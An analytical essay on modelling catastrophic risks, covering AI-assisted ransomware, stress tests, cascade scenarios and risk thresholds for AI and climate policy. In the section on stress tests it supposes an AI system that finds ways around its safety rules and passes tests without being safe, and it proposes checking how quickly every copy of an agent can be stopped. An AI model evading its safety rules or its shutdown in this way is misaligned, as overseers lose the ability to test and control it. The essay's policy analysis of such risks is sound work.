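By linking two models, a modeller can include the otherwise omitted harm that passes from one scenario to another. Suppose every 100 password thefts lead to 20 ransomware attacks, and every 100 ransomware attacks expose enough passwords for 50 more thefts. Each theft then leads to an average of 0.1 further thefts, so the feedback raises the total number of thefts by 11%. If both links were twice as strong, the increase would be 67%, and if both were three times as strong, the total would be ten times as large as it would be without feedback.

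To estimate the links, investigators would have to trace where attackers got their passwords. The modeller would also have to remove the overlap between the two models, because ransomware incident reports already include attacks that began with a stolen password.

A simulation can go further and let attackers and defenders respond to what happens. Suppose profits attract more criminals, and the number of attacks grows by 20% a month. If defenders do nothing, there are 8.9 times as many successful attacks after a year. If defenders cut the success rate by 15% every month, there are only 27% more. If they do the same but start six months late, there are 3.4 times as many. If they cut it by 25% every month from the start, successful attacks fall by 72%.

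The four cases differ only in the rule for defenders' behaviour. That rule is hard to estimate because, as Murray and colleagues note about checking their own models, AI capabilities and attack statistics are changing at the same time. People may also behave differently in a crisis, as banks did in 2008. Still, a six-month delay matters so much in the simulation that modellers have a reason to measure how quickly companies respond.

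One way to judge whether extra detail is worthwhile is to check whether it improves forecasts. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before controlled trials of how much AI helps hackers. One of their models predicts that, once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, each ransomware group will launch enough additional attacks for security firms to notice. Modellers should prefer a model with copulas and feedback only if it beats the simple one on predictions like these.

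### Should modellers just ask for the bottom line?

Experts might allow for all these complications in their heads. In an online discussion of SaferAI's method, a commenter called Fabien suggested describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking them directly how much harm it would do in a year.

He argued that splitting the question leaves out considerations that could each change the answer enormously. Attacks might multiply if they became very profitable, or become less rewarding as victims improved their defences and attackers ran out of easy targets. Governments might intervene if the damage got bad enough. Defenders might use the same AI to find their own weaknesses first. He thought including such considerations mattered more than getting the correlations right.

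Jakub Krys, one of the researchers behind SaferAI's cyber models, repeated the team's view that narrow questions are easier, and added that experts agree on them more readily. He pointed to a standard textbook that cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of splitting questions up, but acknowledged that the studies were old and might not apply to this kind of model. He also wasn't sure that the benefit remained after the modellers combined the answers.

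Fabien didn't think agreement was a good reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. Krys answered that experts who give different totals may simply have imagined different attacks. But he conceded that averaging over their different interpretations might be an advantage, and said he had no good counterargument.

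His better argument is that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. In SaferAI's ransomware model, attackers without AI find it harder to gain extra privileges on a computer than to move to other computers in the network. With the AI of late 2025, moving to other computers is the harder step. A company could use that result to decide what to protect. Experts could name the main obstacles without a model, but their reasoning would be harder to check.

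Krys accepted that independence was a limiting assumption, but he doubted that copulas would help, because experts would have to estimate more numbers and might do it badly. The table above supports his caution about precision. However, assuming independence is also an estimate of the dependence, and in that example it was the worst one available. Modellers could instead show the result for both weak and strong dependence, without claiming to know the right value.

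Fabien seems right about the total, and Krys seems right about what to do with it. SaferAI hopes to collect both direct and detailed estimates and use the direct ones to calibrate the detailed ones, but it has lacked the time and money. Getting estimates from human experts for one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. If the direct estimates were five times as high as the detailed ones, the gap would roughly measure what the experts thought the model had left out, although it could also reflect their general pessimism. Neither method would help much with a cascade that no expert had imagined. For loss of control, Krys says SaferAI is pursuing a much more qualitative approach.

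### Stress tests, forwards and backwards

A stress test doesn't require a probability estimate, because it checks only whether a system would survive a specified disaster. Touzet and colleagues found some form of stress test in every safety-critical industry they reviewed. For example, an aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The U.S. Navy requires measurements and test results to certify a submarine's hull, and won't rely on a probability because nobody can verify one.

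A test can still leave out the cascade. A bank with €50 million of capital and €1 billion of assets would survive a 4% fall in prices with €10 million of capital left. But if forced sales by other banks double the fall to 8%, the bank loses €80 million and fails.

A reverse stress test starts from the failure and works back to its causes. This bank fails if prices fall by 5%, so the tester asks what could cause that. With forced sales, an initial fall of 2.5% would be enough. Engineers similarly search a fault tree for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the disaster. A reverse test makes it harder to choose a comfortable scenario, but the tester can still overlook a cause.

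*Macro stress tests and crises* (2009), an article for the Bank for International Settlements, reports that few if any stress tests of whole financial systems uncovered significant vulnerabilities before 2008. It compared simple stress tests with what happened in a large sample of past banking crises. Unless the economy was already weak, the great majority of scenarios based on historical data were too mild. The statistical relationships in the models also tended to break down. Alfaro (2009), a co-author, lists missed risks and feedback effects among the other explanations people had suggested for the tests' failure.

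In *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (2012), Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis concluded that macro stress tests were "ill-suited as early warning devices" but could be quite effective for managing a crisis that had already begun. This makes sense, because by then supervisors know roughly what kind of shock to test for. In calm times, a bank that passes a mild test may look safer than it is. If that encourages the bank to take more risk, the result is worse than having none.

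Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a complete list of credible accidents for a general-purpose AI system, and a system that finds ways around its safety rules could pass a test without being safe. The people and institutions around the system are easier to test. A hospital can switch off its AI tools for a day and see whether patients still get the right medicines. An AI company can check how long it takes to stop every copy of an agent, including copies that other teams are running. These tests can't prove that the hospital or company could cope with a real disaster, but they can reveal problems that it could fix immediately.

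### Do more connections bring more knowledge?

Undheim and Ahmad (2024) tried to model cascades across the whole world in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio, and financial markets by 2075*. They projected 19 indicators, including output and trade, over 50 years. They began with five scenarios: an economic boom and collapse, a climate disaster, runaway AI, escaped synthetic organisms and a world war. They then combined these, ending with a "monster" scenario in which everything goes wrong.

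They found that the world would recover from even a single deeply catastrophic event within 25 years, but might not recover from several in quick succession. This is plausible, but the calculation provides little evidence for it.

For single disasters, Undheim and Ahmad mostly slowed growth and let the economy recover as it had after past depressions. For combinations of disasters, they made growth negative and allowed little rebound before 2075, so the failure to recover was an input to the model. In the monster scenario, they also multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3.

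Suppose output falls by 4% a year for 25 years, which leaves 36% of it. Making the annual fall 1.3 times as large, to represent the disasters' interaction, leaves 26%. If the 4% decline instead lasts ten years and is followed by 15 years of 2% growth, 89% is left. In this example, the assumption about recovery has a much larger effect than the interaction multiplier.

The paper also gives different answers to its main question of how many simultaneous disasters would put humanity on a path towards extinction. The abstract gives three to five with a modest interaction between disasters. The discussion says severe effects began only with five to seven when two disasters did twice the damage of one. The conclusion says two or more. Different assumptions explain some of the variation, but a reader looking for one number would not know which to use.

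Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge many of these limits. They describe the exercise as working out if-then conditions and say they did not follow the chains of events in detail. They suggest that later researchers use 10, 100 or 1,000 times as many indicators. But 19 indicators can form 171 pairs, and 190 can form 17,955. Unless researchers have data on how the indicators in each pair affect each other, a larger model would mostly add guesses. We also can't use either DICE or Undheim and Ahmad's model to estimate how likely a real economy is to recover, because DICE has recovery built into its equations and their model has the lack of recovery built in.

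### Deciding when the number is unreliable

A government may have to decide before any of these repairs produces a reliable estimate. It can set a limit on the estimated risk, leave a margin for error, or forbid certain outcomes without relying on an estimate.

The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. No plant could run long enough to prove that it meets this benchmark, so the regulator has to rely on a model. AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds, but Murray and colleagues want governments or developers to set risk thresholds like the nuclear one. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explored this idea in a 2024 paper.

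If a regulator allowed at most a 1% chance of the attack on the water company, the model with independent steps would pass easily. The model with a leak term and a common cause would fail on its central estimate but pass at the low end of its range. The regulator would have to say in advance which figure counts and which omissions are unacceptable. Otherwise, a company that does its own modelling would have a reason to leave the leak term at zero. Touzet and colleagues suggest that independent experts audit the models, which would help, though auditors can also disagree about a leak term.

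A safety margin is protection beyond what the estimate seems to require. The cost, such as that of a higher sea wall or longer testing, is usually visible, and somebody pays it whether or not the disaster comes. Margins protect well against measurement errors of a known size, but less well when the model has the wrong structure. In the water company example, a tenfold margin would not have covered the 22-fold increase. At Fukushima, doubling the water height the plant had prepared for would still have left it 2 metres short.

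Precautionary limits depend less on the estimate. *Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes actuaries and climate scientists, argues that policy shouldn't rely on central estimates of warming. It calls on governments to treat crossing climate tipping points, mass displacement and warming above 1.5°C as well outside the risks they are willing to take. Actuaries use similar reasoning to keep insurers solvent.

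Such a limit is simple to state but gives little guidance once it is about to be crossed. According to the report, warming already averaged 1.4°C over the past decade, so governments also need a way to compare 1.7°C with 2°C. Trust and colleagues therefore propose a recovery plan, with measures such as cutting methane quickly and halting deforestation.

Precautions can also conflict. Air pollution is harmful, but Trust and colleagues estimate that its particles have offset about 0.5°C of warming by reflecting sunlight and helping clouds form. Cleaning the air removes this cooling, so in the short run a rule against poisoning people would conflict with a rule against taking risks with the climate.

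Touzet and colleagues apply the strictest kind of limit to AI. They argue that some harms are so severe that developers should have to prove their probability is zero, and they say nobody can currently do this for advanced AI. Taken literally, the rule would stop every system that might contribute to one of those harms, including systems that defenders would use. That could be right if the danger is great enough, but the government would need some estimate of the danger to know.

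It would also have to accept false alarms. Suppose releasing an AI system might cause a disaster costing $100 billion, and a pause costing $2 billion would prevent it. The pause is worthwhile on average if the chance of disaster is above 2%. If the estimate of that chance has the same range as the water company's, the expected benefit of the pause could be anywhere from $0.27 billion to $7.4 billion.

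At the central estimate of 2.2%, the pause is barely worthwhile. A government that paused 45 such systems would prevent about one disaster on average and spend $90 billion. At least 40 of the pauses would probably look like mistakes afterwards, even though each was a reasonable decision. People might then ignore the next warning. An alarm can also come from an error. Central banks, for example, adopted the climate damage estimate that its authors later retracted.

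These drawbacks are a good reason to prefer precautions that a government can reverse. For example, a government can end a three-month delay to the release of a model's weights if the alarm proves false, but it can't undo the release. During the delay, researchers could run experiments to test whether one successful step makes the next more likely.
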